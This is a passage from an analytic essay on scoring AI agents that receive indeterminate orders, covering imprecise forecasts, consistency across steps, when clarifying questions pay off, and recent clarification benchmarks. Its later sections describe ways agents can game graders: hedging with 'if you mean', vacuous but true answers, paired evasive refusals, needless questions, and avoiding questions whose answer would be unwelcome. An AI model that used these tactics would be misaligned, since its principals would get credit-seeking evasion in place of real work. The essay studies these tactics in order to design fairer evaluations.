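An agent with no idea what the dispatcher will say shows why. Its honest report is "anywhere from 0 to 100 percent", a range that includes both certainty that the reply will be "mass" and certainty that it will be "weight". Under a proper rule, this report must therefore score at least as well as any other, whichever reply the dispatcher gives. Agents with narrower ranges would then have a reason to report the widest range, unless their honest reports always scored just as well.

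Singh and colleagues summarise earlier results that support the same conclusion. Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues showed in 2012 that a scoring rule must either weaken the incentive to be honest or let precise forecasts beat some imprecise ones in every case. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler showed in 2015 that these compromises can reward false precision. Jason Konek has argued that imprecision itself prevents anyone from finding a rule like those for exact forecasts, which would mean that a better formula can't solve the problem.

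Singh and colleagues recover honest reporting by bringing in the person who will use the forecast. Suppose the firm has to act on a single probability. It tells the agent beforehand that it will use the midpoint of the reported range, and it pays the agent according to how well the resulting decision turns out. The agent can now compare reports because it knows what the firm will do with each. An honest report is never worse than another, but others can do equally well. If the honest report is "50 to 70 percent", reporting "60 percent" or "40 to 80 percent" gives the firm the same midpoint, so the firm can't tell how uncertain the agent is.

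The solution is to choose the combining rule at random after the agent has reported. The firm announces only the chances of each rule, and every weighting of the two ends of the range must be possible. Suppose the firm draws a number *λ* uniformly between 0 and 1, gives a weight of *λ* to the bottom of the range and 1 − *λ* to the top, and scores the resulting probability with a Brier score. The agent applies the same weights to its own beliefs. If it believes the probability is 50 to 70 percent and reports that range, the firm's probability matches its own for every *λ*. If it reports 60 percent instead, the two match only when *λ* is one half, and the false precision adds about 0.003 to the expected penalty. This incentive is small, but it makes the rule strictly proper, and the firm can enlarge it by raising the payments.

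The method assumes that the agent will use the firm's weights to resolve its own indecision. An agent that prepares for the worst whatever weights the firm draws may prefer a different report. The method also needs an event that eventually happens or doesn't, such as the dispatcher saying "mass". It can't elicit an honest range for "A is heavier" when the reference is divided, because no later event will make that claim true or false.

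## Splitting between candidates over several steps

Many orders take several steps, and an agent can go by mass at one step and by weight at another. Suppose the order is to ship "the heavier crate", and the firm has only one lander to send. On Monday the agent goes by mass and sends the lander to A. On Tuesday the agent goes by weight and packs B. The lander arrives for A, which nobody has packed, so no crate leaves.

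Reserving the lander for A was right if "heavier" means more mass, and packing B was right if it means more weight. An assessor who marks each step by the some-candidate rule will record two successes. If the two meanings count equally, each step scores 0.5, and the average is also 0.5. But the firm wanted a crate shipped, and the agent didn't ship one on either meaning.

As with the order to load and log the heavier crate, the assessor should score the whole course of action under each candidate before combining the scores. Packing B is useful on the weight reading only if the lander is going to B, and a separate mark of 0.5 for packing leaves out that condition.

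| Plan | On mass | On weight | Three verdicts | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve for A, pack A | 1 | 0 | Indeterminate | 0.5 |
| Reserve for B, pack B | 0 | 1 | Indeterminate | 0.5 |
| Reserve for A, pack B | 0 | 0 | Failure | 0 |
| Reserve for B, pack A | 0 | 0 | Failure | 0 |

The agent could also have avoided this failure by looking ahead. Once the lander was heading to A, packing B would fail on both candidates, while packing A would at least have succeeded on mass.

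### Two offers

Looking ahead doesn't help when each step pays off separately. The pair of bets that Bradley borrowed comes from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010). Both bets are on a claim such as "it will rain tomorrow", and anyone who takes both is sure to gain 5. The philosopher Sarah Moss adapts them to Alpha, who is about to enter the Cabinet, the machine that leaves no fact about whether Alpha is the later person, Omega. Under the first offer, Alpha pays 10 now and Omega gets 25. Under the second, Alpha gets 15 now and Omega pays 25. Alpha cares only about Alpha's own interests and knows from the start that both offers are coming.

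| What Alpha does | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the first offer | +15 | −10 |
| Accepts only the second offer | −10 | +15 |
| Accepts both | +5 | +5 |
| Refuses both | 0 | 0 |

If Alpha is not Omega, Alpha does best to refuse the first offer, which costs 10 and returns nothing. If Alpha is Omega, Alpha does best to refuse the second, which brings in 15 and costs 25. Caprice, applied to one offer at a time, therefore allows Alpha to refuse both and miss the sure gain of 5 from accepting both.

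Weatherson's version of Caprice applies to whole courses of action and allows only those that are best in at least one column. It rules out refusing both offers, but also accepting both, which is the only course that gains in both columns. The lowest-score rule and the equal-weights rule rank accepting both offers first. With equal weights, accepting both is worth 5, and accepting either one alone is worth 2.5.

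Refusing both only misses a gain, but switching can also cause a loss. In an example from Williams, Alpha invests $100 for Omega's benefit, and the broker then offers to cancel the contract and refund half the money. If Alpha is not Omega, accepting the refund gains Alpha $50. But if Alpha invests and then cancels, Alpha loses $50 overall, whether or not Alpha is Omega. Someone who chose at random at each step, with even chances, would lose $50 this way a quarter of the time.

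A fixed set of weights prevents both mistakes. If *w* is the weight on Alpha's being Omega, the first of Moss's offers is worth 25*w* − 10 and the second is worth 15 − 25*w*. The first is worth accepting when *w* is above 0.4 and the second when *w* is below 0.6, so at least one offer is worth accepting whatever the value of *w*. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person must have exact probabilities. That is hard to accept when there is no fact for the probabilities to be about, but the argument gives an assessor who does use weights a good reason not to change them partway through a job.

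### Do past choices bind?

An assessor can look back over the whole course, but an agent has to choose one step at a time. Williams doubts that anyone could choose in advance a complete plan for every situation that might arise, and thinks a theory of decision should give advice that people can use. Moss discusses two rules for single steps:

- Liberal: the agent may do whatever is best on some sharpening, whatever it did before.
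- Restrictive: each choice rules out the sharpenings it conflicts with, and later choices must be best on one that remains.

Under Restrictive, refusing the first offer rules out the sharpening on which Alpha is Omega, so Alpha must accept the second. Likewise, reserving the lander for A rules out weight as a candidate, so the agent must pack A. Williams develops a version of this rule in which the agent keeps a list of the sharpenings not yet ruled out and crosses some off each time it acts.

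A choice may rule out only some of the possibilities. Suppose an agent has to keep heavy crates off a weak floor, and the line between heavy and light could fall anywhere from 100 to 400 kilograms. If the agent treats a 200-kilogram crate as heavy, it must also treat a 250-kilogram crate as heavy, but it may still treat a 150-kilogram crate as either heavy or light.

The main argument for Restrictive is that it prevents sure losses, such as the one from investing and then cancelling. Elga, who accepts neither rule, argues against Restrictive with an example. Sally cares only about money and has no precise view about whether it will rain. On one occasion she refuses a first bet and is then offered a second, and on another she is offered only the second. Accepting the second bet has the same consequences both times, and her beliefs about the rain are the same, so it is hard to see why she would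 be rationally required to accept it on one occasion but not the other. She might have planned to accept it after refusing the first, but she doesn't mind breaking plans, and Elga finds a rule against breaking plans as such implausible.

Moss defends Liberal by comparing Alpha with people who change their minds between incommensurable values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a legal career and a career as a clarinetist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because a slight improvement to the legal career wouldn't make it the better choice. Suppose this person turns down a law firm to play the clarinet, then turns down an orchestra to study law again. They may end up worse off than if they had stuck to either career, but choosing music once doesn't oblige them to keep choosing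 it. On this view, Alpha may likewise refuse the first offer while treating Omega as a stranger, then refuse the second while treating Omega as Alpha.

I find this convincing for careers, where years of experience can change what a person cares about. It is less convincing when Alpha expected both offers and they arrive minutes apart. Elga's example also stipulates that the person's view of the claim doesn't change between the bets. Williams notes, however, that Ruth Chang has argued that choices between conflicting values do bind, because someone who resolves them one way and then the other can end up definitely worse off.

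A person who changes careers bears the loss themselves, but when a firm's agent switches, the firm bears it. Even if Liberal is right that neither refusal was irrational, the assessor can still mark down the two refusals together without deciding which one was the mistake. Sally's case is about what a person should do next, so it doesn't show that an assessor must ignore what the person did earlier.

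### Making up one's mind

An agent can follow Restrictive just by acting consistently, without changing its opinions. Williams also develops a stronger view, called mind-making, on which an agent that must act on an indeterminate question makes a judgement about it. The judgement is groundless, because the agent could just as well have judged the other way, but it binds the agent's later conduct.

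Suppose someone at a party said something that was a borderline case of promising to vote for Mary. If they now vote for Mary because of it, they also resolve to treat such words as a promise in future, and they come to believe that the words were a promise. Someone who takes one of two equally good cupcakes makes no such commitment.

Williams came to this view partly because of another puzzle of Elga's. The broker offers Alpha the original investment, but this time Alpha may also wait five minutes, receive a few dollars (worth 1) and then choose. Waiting seems obviously right, since it keeps both options open and pays a little.

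But if Alpha expects to pick at random later, waiting is worth the same as letting a coin decide for a bonus of 1, so Caprice forbids waiting too.

Under mind-making, Alpha assumes that the later choice will be rational. On the sharpening where Alpha is Omega, the rational choice is to invest (worth 100), so waiting is worth 101. On the other, the rational choice is to reject the offer (worth −90), so waiting is worth −89. Waiting is now best on both sharpenings, which is the correct result.

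To make the same assumption about past choices, Alpha has to drop any sharpening on which an earlier choice was irrational. This is why Williams thinks the choice has to change what Alpha believes. The drawback is that, on each sharpening, Alpha is certain of a later choice even though it knows the chances are even. Williams finds mind-making attractive but doesn't make the whole theory depend on it. At each step, Alpha could instead follow the best complete plan on some remaining sharpening, and all such plans include waiting.

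Elga objects to the idea that acting should change beliefs. Suppose a person is undecided about the weather and may reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket. If acting narrowed their beliefs, putting on the poncho would make them more confident of rain, even though their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

Williams can reply that someone who assumes their own choices are rational learns something from making one. That might work when, unlike with rain, there is no independent fact to get wrong. Even then, the agent's only evidence that "heavier" means mass would be that it had arbitrarily shipped A.

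An assessor shouldn't demand mind-making, because scoring whole courses already penalises an agent that reserves the lander for A and packs B. The assessor doesn't have to find out what the agent believes. Scoring whole courses also catches a case that Restrictive can miss. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide where to send the lander, and the result is A. The toss takes neither side, so on Williams's account it gives no reason to rule out weight, but packing B would still leave the firm with no crate.

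Requiring earlier choices to bind later ones would also forbid a good hedge. If Alpha accepts the first of Moss's two offers, Restrictive rules out the sharpening on which Alpha is not Omega, so Alpha must refuse the second. Alpha then risks losing 10, whereas accepting both offers would have guaranteed a gain of 5.

Mind-making also gives the agent too much authority over the order. The firm needs the agent to treat "heavier" consistently until the crate has gone, but it doesn't need the agent to decide permanently what the firm's own word means. The agent can note in the log that it went by mass for this shipment, so the firm knows which meaning it used and the next decision stays open.

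### Dividing independent orders

Switching between candidates isn't always a fault. An agent that ships A for five of the ten identical orders and B for the other five switches as openly as the agent that wasted the lander, but each of its deliveries is correct under one candidate.

Restrictive seems too strict here, because it would forbid this division: the first shipment of A would rule out weight for the remaining nine orders. The lowest-score rule favours dividing the orders, and the weighted sum with equal weights ranks this equal to shipping A every time. An agent might also divide them deliberately, because a firm that gets some of each crate is less exposed to an arbitrary choice.

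The assessor can distinguish harmful switching from deliberate division by comparing the agent's course of action with the alternatives it had. Switching is harmful if one of those alternatives would have done at least as well on every candidate and better on at least one, and the agent missed it by changing candidates.

| What the agent does | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves the lander for A, then packs B | Reserving it for A and packing A | Worse on mass, equal on weight |
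| Refuses both offers | Accepting both | 5 worse on both sharpenings |
| Invests, then cancels | Rejecting the investment at the start | $50 worse on both sharpenings |
| Divides ten orders equally | Shipping A every time | Worse on mass, better on weight |

Shipping both crates every time would still be better than dividing the orders between them. If an agent could have shipped both but alternated instead, its only mistake was missing that better hedge. The mistake wasn't inconsistency, and always shipping A wouldn't have fixed it.

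The assessor also has to decide which steps belong to the same course. If scores add across steps, this decision doesn't affect a weighted sum, because combining the candidates' scores at each step gives the same total as combining them at the end. It does affect the result under the lowest-score rule. Each shipment in the divided run has a lowest score of 0, so scoring the ten shipments separately gives a total of 0. As one course, the shipments score 5 on each candidate, so the lowest total is 5.

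It is reasonable to group steps when the value of one depends on another, or when the principal cares about their combined result. Identical orders can belong together for this reason. If the customer could use the ten crates only as a matching set, splitting the orders equally between mass and weight would score 0 on both, just as packing the wrong crate for the lander did.

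## Asking for clarification when there is no fact to report

An agent that can reach the firm can ask whether "heavier" meant mass or weight. But if no fact settles this, nobody at the firm knows the answer either. It's then unclear what the agent gains by asking, or why obeying the reply counts as following the original order.

### Three things an answer can do

Suppose the agent asks, "More mass or more weight?" The dispatcher might give any of these replies:

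- "More weight. I wanted to take the load off that floor."
- "Nobody thought about it. Go by weight."
- "Either. We only need a crate on board to test the lander."

The reply about the floor reveals what the dispatcher meant, so it reports a fact about the word in the original order. "Go by weight" settles a question that was open until then. "Either" shows that the difference doesn't matter for the firm's purpose. That reply may report a fact about the purpose, but it leaves the word as indeterminate as before.

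The distinction matters when the agent has already acted. Suppose it shipped crate A under the same order last month. If the dispatcher meant weight all along, that shipment was a mistake, though perhaps an excusable one. If the dispatcher has only now decided on weight, last month's shipment is still a success on mass and a failure on weight. If the firm only ever needed some crate on board, the shipment met the goal.

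Whether the agent is asking for a fact or a decision also affects who can answer. A colleague or an old memo can reveal what the dispatcher meant, but only somebody with authority over the order can decide what it will mean. If two managers disagree about what the dispatcher meant, at least one of them is wrong. Neither is wrong if they make different decisions about the order, so the agent then has to find out which manager outranks the other.

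Courts often treat a decision about a word's meaning as if it revealed a fact. The court in the fish-oil case applied its chosen meaning of "fish" to casks that the inspector had already gauged. An assessor reviewing last month's shipment usually doesn't have to choose a meaning and can leave the verdict indeterminate.

The wording of a reply doesn't reliably show whether the speaker is reporting an earlier intention or making a new choice. A dispatcher who never thought about the difference between mass and weight may still say "I meant weight", especially if the agent asked, "Which did you mean?" A better question is, "Did you have mass or weight in mind? If not, which do you want, or does it not matter?"

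### When a question is worth its cost

The standard test for whether to ask a question is the value-of-information rule. The agent compares the score it expects if it acts now with the score it expects if it chooses after hearing the answer. It should ask if the gain is greater than the score it would lose by asking.

Suppose first that the term has a hidden referent, equally likely to be mass or weight. Without asking, the agent does best by shipping both crates, which scores 0.7. With the answer, it can ship the right crate and score 1. The answer raises the score by 0.3 and asking lowers it by 0.1, so the agent should ask.

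The gain from asking depends on how well the agent could do without the answer and how reliable the answer is. If the firm can send only one crate, acting now has an expected score of 0.5, and the gain rises to 0.5. If the agent is already 95 percent sure that the dispatcher meant weight, shipping B has an expected score of 0.95, and the gain is too small to offset the penalty for asking. If the dispatcher misremembers one time in five, asking raises the expected score only from 0.7 to 0.8, which just offsets the penalty.

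The answer to a clarifying question can be informative without helping an agent decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights that the same airline operates but that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers wouldn't help the agent choose, but asking about an arrival deadline could settle the choice.

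If asking carries no penalty, an agent that uses answers well can't expect a question to lower its score, because it can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) derive a version of this result for questions that change what the agent knows but not which actions are available or the value of each action.

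"Go by weight" breaks that condition because it changes the score for shipping A. Suppose the lander has room only for A, and the agent counts mass and weight equally. Shipping A without asking scores 0.5. If the agent thinks the firm would choose weight with 80 percent probability, asking lowers the expected score for shipping A to 0.2, even if asking itself carries no penalty. Asking couldn't lower the expected score if the reply only revealed a hidden referent, because an agent that was 80 percent sure of hearing "weight" from a reliable dispatcher would already be 80 percent sure that the order meant weight.

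This scoring gives an agent a reason to keep quiet when it expects an unwelcome decision, and a firm should not reward that. One remedy is to score the decision to ask using the candidates' weights instead of the agent's forecast of the reply. The expected score for shipping A is then 0.5 whether or not the agent asks, so a free question can no longer lower the agent's expected score. In the original case, asking has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, compared with 0.7 for shipping both.

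An assessor without weights can compare worst cases. The agent gets 0.9 if it asks, whichever crate the firm chooses, and the worst score for shipping both is 0.7. The arithmetic of the value-of-information rule still applies, but the gain of 0.3 now measures the waste that the firm avoids by choosing, not the value of learning a fact. The answer "either" is worth just as much, because it also lets the agent ship one crate without risking failure.

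### Which order to score after the reply

The 0.9 for asking assumes that the assessor scores the shipment by the firm's reply. Suppose the firm says "mass", the agent ships A, and the assessor goes on scoring by the original candidates:

| What the agent does | On mass | On weight | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships both without asking | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Asks, hears "mass" and ships both anyway | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
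| Ships A without asking | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Asks, hears "mass" and ships A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |

The obedient agent ranks last, with a score of 0 under the lowest-score rule. The firm received the crate it named, but the shipment still fails on weight, and the agent would have done better to ignore the reply.

This problem doesn't arise when the answer reveals what the dispatcher meant, because the assessor can then drop the other candidate as a mistake. When the answer is a decision instead, it doesn't show that the rejected candidate was a mistake, so the assessor needs another reason to drop it.

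One possible reason is that the reply replaces the order. A firm may change its orders, so after the reply the agent is working under "ship the crate with more mass". But a firm can also reply, "Forget it, just send us a photo of the crates." An agent that sends the photo has done nothing wrong, but it hasn't shipped the heavier crate on any reading. The assessor should therefore treat a reply as clarification only if it chooses one of the candidates or permits the agent to act on any of them. Any other reply withdraws the order, and the agent's record should show it as withdrawn instead of fulfilled.

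Alternatively, the original order may have included an unspoken instruction to follow the principal's later guidance wherever the wording doesn't settle what to do. An agent that obeys the reply then meets the original order whether "heavier" refers to mass or weight, and the assessor doesn't need to replace that order. This explains why ignoring the reply seems like disobedience to the original order too. But the principal must still be able to reply. Someone who has died can't settle a dispute about the wording of their will, so somebody else has to decide without their authority.

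The two accounts give the same scores for the crates, but they can differ if the dispatcher has left and a successor replies. If a reply replaces the order, the successor needs only the authority to give orders now. If the original order provided for someone to settle the matter later, the successor must also be someone it allowed to do so. On either account, the reply governs only what the agent does afterwards.

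### Deciding later

Elga's puzzle about waiting raises the same difficulty. If Alpha expects to pick at random later, Caprice forbids accepting a few dollars to delay the decision by five minutes, even though waiting would leave every option open.

If Alpha asks, the firm makes the later choice instead of Alpha's later self. Suppose the firm is equally likely to say "mass" or "weight", and the assessor keeps the original candidates. Asking then has an expected score of 0.45 on each candidate, while shipping both scores 0.7 on each. So any rule that prefers an act that is better on every candidate will reject asking, as Caprice does.

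Williams considers several ways to make waiting permissible. One is to let Alpha choose a plan at the start, such as "wait, then invest". But nobody can plan for every remote event that might change the offer, such as a vote at the United Nations.

Planning helps even less when the agent asks for clarification. Williams notes that people can plan their own later acts, but a poor darts player can't simply choose to throw and hit the bullseye. Similarly, the agent can't simply choose to ask and be told "mass".

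Mind-making permits waiting by having Alpha assume, on each sharpening, that the later choice will be what that sharpening recommends. Anyone who accepts Moss's Liberal rule will resist this assumption, since Liberal doesn't let earlier choices bind later ones.

If we make the same assumption about the firm, asking scores 0.9 on both mass and weight, but the assumption fits a firm badly. A firm that replies "weight" is choosing what to do next, not reporting what the order meant, so it hasn't made an error even if "heavier" refers to mass. Scoring the shipment by the firm's reply gives the same 0.9 without assuming that the firm has a correct answer to find. It also lets the firm say "mass" this month and "weight" next month, much as Liberal would.

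Caprice forbids asking even then. Shipping A scores 1 on mass and shipping B scores 1 on weight, so asking, which scores 0.9, is never best. Williams's reply works for waiting because Alpha receives money for it, but asking lowers the score, and under Caprice a reduction of 0.01 would be enough to forbid it. Caprice is a poor way to score agents that can ask, because it never lets them accept a lower score to get an answer.

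The dispatcher's reply, "Go by weight", is an instruction whether the dispatcher thought hard about it or tossed a coin, so Williams's distinction between choosing and tossing a coin makes no difference for the agent.

### How evaluations score agents that ask

In recent evaluations of AI agents, the answer to a clarifying question nearly always reveals a fact about what the simulated user wants. The designers already know this fact, and the agent has to find it out or guess.

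*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents video from a wearable camera and had them carry out the wearer's requests on simulated websites. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to any of several things in view, and the designers had fixed which one the wearer meant. When an agent asked its first question, it received a prepared reply that identified the intended thing without naming any item on the website. Agents were scored only on the final state of the website, so an agent that guessed correctly could get full marks without asking.

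Across four models, agents succeeded in 78 of 112 runs of these tasks. Chen and colleagues reviewed what each agent knew when it chose its item. In 69 of the 78 successes, there were still at least two plausible referents that required different items. In three others, the agent had asked for clarification and received a reply. These were the only runs of the 112 in which an agent asked. In three more, the agent didn't need to ask, because the video made the referent clear or the same item suited every plausible reading. The remaining three were unclear.

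A success rate of 70 percent is therefore weak evidence of whether these agents could recognise an unresolved reference. Some guesses may have rested on good but inconclusive clues, and the final score doesn't separate those from luck. If there were no hidden referent, there would be no correct guess, and each of the 69 choices would be a commitment that succeeds on one candidate and may fail on another. The prepared reply would be a decision, so a fair test would have to run each task with different replies and check that the agent follows the one it receives.

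*Recognising an unclear request.* In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) directly scores the decision to ask. A single confidence level doesn't distinguish a difficult action from an unclear request, and only an unclear request calls for a question. Matsnev therefore prompts the agent to report two numbers, its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request, and makes it ask when its uncertainty about the request reaches a threshold.

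Half the tasks in the two test sets built for this purpose lack details the agent needs. The score is again F1, which here combines the share of the agent's questions that concern underspecified tasks with the share of underspecified tasks on which it asks. On household tasks, averaged over five models, reporting two numbers raised F1 by 73 percent over reporting one, and by 36 percent over a method that also keeps past confidence reports in the agent's memory. An agent that asks about every task already gets an F1 of 0.67, so these gains need to be judged against that baseline.

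This score depends less on a hidden referent than a score for the final outcome does. It uses only the label "underspecified", so the same formula would work with the label "indeterminate". The agent's second number would need a new definition, though, because it measures whether details are missing, and in the crates case the firm has no missing detail to supply. The label would also have to take the options into account. When the choice is between B and C, "heavier" is still indeterminate, but the agent doesn't need to ask because C is heavier on both readings.

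AM-Bench marks every version of a task against the same intended task. Huang and colleagues did not reply when agents asked questions, but estimated afterwards how much a reply would have helped. For each run that contained a question, they replaced the result with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. This assumes that the reply would have supplied everything missing and that the agent would then have worked as well as if it had known from the start.

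Replies to the agents' questions raised the estimated success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when a constraint was missing. The agents rarely asked about missing constraints, so replies could have helped in few of those runs. The rate of asking also depended on the harness, the software that supplies a model with its context and tools. When instructions were unclear, agents asked questions in 26.6 percent of runs with one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three.

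An indeterminate order has no single complete version. The estimate could instead use one complete version for each candidate: "ship the crate with more mass" and "ship the crate with more weight". If the system does well on both, deciding on either one would help. But the runs in which the system doesn't ask a question would still need a combined score from the original candidates, so the estimated gain would depend on the scoring rule.

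*Comparing runs with and without the question.* CLEAT, the training method behind the example of the two flights, measures the value of a question by continuing the same conversation in two ways, with the same hidden user goal. In one continuation the agent asks the question, and in the other it proceeds as it normally would, which may include asking something else. The question's value is how much better the task turns out in the first continuation than in the second. This value can be negative even when asking carries no penalty, because the agent may misuse the answer.

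A small model trained on these comparisons had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It beat the best alternative by 13.2 percentage points on travel planning and by 6.5 points on judging whether an instruction was underspecified. In six settings, the designers also tried steering the training towards questions that revealed the most about the user. This improved the results over no steering in four settings but lowered them by 3.3 and 2.0 points in the other two. Steering by the value of the question did best in all six, which supports the distinction between informative answers and useful ones.

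CLEAT relies on a hidden referent more heavily than the other evaluations because it has to hold the user's goal fixed across the two continuations. With the crates, the goal becomes definite only if the agent asks. The score for asking (0.9) is therefore based on the firm's reply, while the score for shipping both (0.7) is based on the original candidates. An assessor can still report the difference of 0.2, but should say that the two scores don't measure success at the same goal.

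Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an agent that applies the value-of-information rule while it works. It lists several things the user may have meant, estimates how likely each is, and simulates the user's answers. It asks only if the expected result after an answer, minus a penalty for asking, is better than the expected result of acting now. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked did about 6 points worse than Nguyen-Hien's agent.

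In a separate test on ambiguous questions, the agent asked fewer clarifying questions when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. It also needed fewer questions and corrections in total, because a correction can supply the same information as a reply.

For an indeterminate order, the agent would have to replace its estimates of what the user meant with weights on the candidates. If crate A arrives and the firm says, "No, we go by weight", it hasn't corrected an error, because nothing made A the wrong crate when the agent shipped it. The firm has only now decided, and the assessor shouldn't apply that decision retroactively. Acting first is also a worse substitute for asking when the action is hard to undo, and a crate is much harder to bring back from the Moon than an answer is to rewrite.

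The simulated users would also need to change. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model play the user and tell it what the user wants, but a test of indeterminate orders needs a user who has no answer until somebody asks. If a language model chooses the answer, it may tend to favour one candidate, so it would be better for the designers to assign the replies in advance.

For the crates, the test could use three replies: "mass", "weight" and "either". An agent that asks and follows the reply would score 0.9 each time. An agent that asks but ships A regardless would score 0.9 after "mass" or "either" and 0 after "weight", averaging 0.6. If "mass" were the only reply, both agents would score 0.9. A fourth version of the test could leave the question unanswered. The agent should then ship both, which scores 0.6 after the deduction for asking.

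## Telling a justified hedge from evasion

An agent that asks "More mass or more weight?" may want to ship the right crate or to put off shipping anything, and the wording is the same in both cases. A hedge or question is justified if the indeterminacy gives the agent a good reason for it, and evasive if the agent only uses the indeterminacy as an excuse. Each family of scoring rules can give credit for evasion.

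### How each rule can reward evasion

Supertruth is easiest to exploit when the assessor scores the agent's statements. An agent that answers every question about the crates with "one of the two is heavier" never says anything false. If the assessor counts supertrue statements, this agent gets a perfect score even though the firm learns nothing from its answers.

The wording of a rule can also create a loophole. In classical logic, "don't break promises", "never make it true that you broke a promise" and "make sure you keep your promises" are equivalent. Williams points out that they differ for someone who thinks borderline claims are neither true nor false. For that person, the second rule allows every borderline case of promise-breaking.

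Suppose the agent refuses to ship A on Monday because "heavier" might mean more weight, and refuses to ship B on Tuesday because it might mean more mass. The first refusal was wrong only on the mass reading and the second only on the weight reading, so it isn't true of either that it broke the order, even though no crate has left. The assessor can close this loophole by judging the two refusals together, because shipping neither crate breaks the order on both readings. "Make sure you keep the order" is too strict instead. The agent can comply only by shipping both crates, and if the lander has room for only one, it can argue that none of its options were allowed.

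Weighted sums can favour a weak action that is safe on every candidate. Suppose the agent can send the firm a report on its crates instead of shipping one, and the report is worth 0.15 on any reading. With two equally weighted candidates, shipping A scores 0.5 and beats the report. But if "heavier" had ten equally weighted candidates, each favouring a different crate, shipping any one crate would score 0.1 and the report would win. The agent therefore gains by finding more things the word might mean.

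Matching can reward an agent whose choices have nothing to do with the request, such as one that ships whichever crate a randomly ordered stock list prints first. Language models have similar habits. Ellinger and Groh tested conversations that introduced three things in every possible order. When the user asked for simple language, models chose the third thing about 43 percent of the time and the second about 23 percent, although the order had no bearing on the question.

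Agents can exploit a rule that rewards asking if they get the credit before they have done anything with the answer. The AM-Bench estimates credit any run that contains a question with the agent's usual result on complete instructions. Huang and colleagues counted any explicit request for information, approval or permission that the task needed, even if no answer followed, so an assessor who marked agents this way would give credit for just asking "May I go ahead?"

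### What graders accept as a good reply

Ellinger and Groh's test of "Why can it fly?" shows how lenient a grader can be. It has 227 conversations in which two of the three things mentioned fit the question, such as a helicopter and an owl but not a drum. An AI grader classifies each reply as an answer, a hedge, a clarification, a refusal or an empty reply. Its category matched a human's in 98 percent of 500 cases. The test then marks each reply as correct or incorrect, and separately records whether it was "direct", meaning it named everything that fits and nothing else.

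| Reply | Category | Correct? | Direct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The helicopter flies because it has rotors." | Answer | No | No |
| "The helicopter has rotors and the owl has wings." | Answer | Yes | Yes |
| "If you mean the helicopter, it has rotors." | Hedge | Yes | No |
| "Do you mean the helicopter or the owl?" | Clarification | Yes | Yes |
| "What do you mean?" | Clarification | Yes | No |

Adding "if you mean" turns a wrong answer into a correct one, even though the reply still leaves out the owl. The results in English show how much depends on this leniency:

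| Model | Correct | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 30% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 61% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 7% |

DeepSeek v3 looks four times as good as the two smallest models by the first measure and slightly worse than both by the second. An indirect reply may still be honest, because a model can cautiously mention one thing without trying to dodge the question. But the correctness score can't distinguish that model from one that has learned to start every reply with "if you mean".

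Ellinger and Groh also trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer direct replies to incorrect ones. On new kinds of question, averaged over five languages, its correct replies rose from 13 to 96 percent, but only 43 percent of those were direct. After training, 60 percent of all its replies were requests for clarification and 36 percent were hedges. It also hedged and asked for clarification much more often in conversations where only one thing fitted the question. Its correctness score there stayed about the same because the grader accepts needless questions too. Only nine of the 1,388 training examples came from these clear conversations, which probably explains much of the change.

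Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule in *Hidden in Plain Sight* for instructions about pictures. In one example, the instruction is to turn off "the computer" and put it away, but there is more than one on the desk. A reply passes if it acknowledges the several possible referents and asks which one the user means, or if it gives instructions for all of them. On the 82 tasks of this kind, OpenAI's o3 passed 38 percent of the time and GPT-4o passed 37 percent.

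The full test has more than 600 tasks, including some that refer to missing objects or ask for something impossible. When Yan and colleagues let the models choose between asking and answering, o3 asked in 14 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 52 percent. When they required the models to ask a question, the pass rates rose to 95 and 96 percent. The prompt didn't reveal what was wrong, so a relevant question is good evidence that the model could find the problem. However, every task has a problem, so a model that questions every instruction isn't penalized, and the results can't show whether it would accept a sound instruction.

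Graders can also be too harsh on questions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) had two people mark models' answers to factual questions, some of which lacked the name of the thing they were about. The marking scheme counted a reply that only asked for the missing name as an abstention, but the markers often marked such replies incorrect. Both did so for all 19 of the examples they shared, so their high agreement hid the mistake. Sadi and colleagues eventually relabelled 247 requests and refusals as abstentions. A question is neither right nor wrong until somebody answers it, so graders need a separate category for questions.

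### Does the hedging stop when the case is clear?

An assessor can remove the indeterminacy and see whether the agent commits to a choice. Crate C has both more mass and more weight than crate B, so it is heavier in either sense. If an agent choosing between them hedges or asks what "heavier" means, it isn't responding to indeterminacy.

A more exacting test is to have the agent compare crate B with a series of crates of different masses on the Moon. The agent should hedge only from 100 to about 600 kilograms, where the two readings disagree. An agent that hedges at 50 and 1,000 kilograms, where the readings agree, is probably just cautious or lazy.

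Several studies have made such comparisons, although most assume that unclear requests have a hidden correct referent. Sadi and colleagues gave five open models 142 questions in two versions. In one pair, the complete version asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the other asked, "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 34 percent of the time when the name was missing, but they seldom did so needlessly, failing to answer only 12 of the 710 complete questions.

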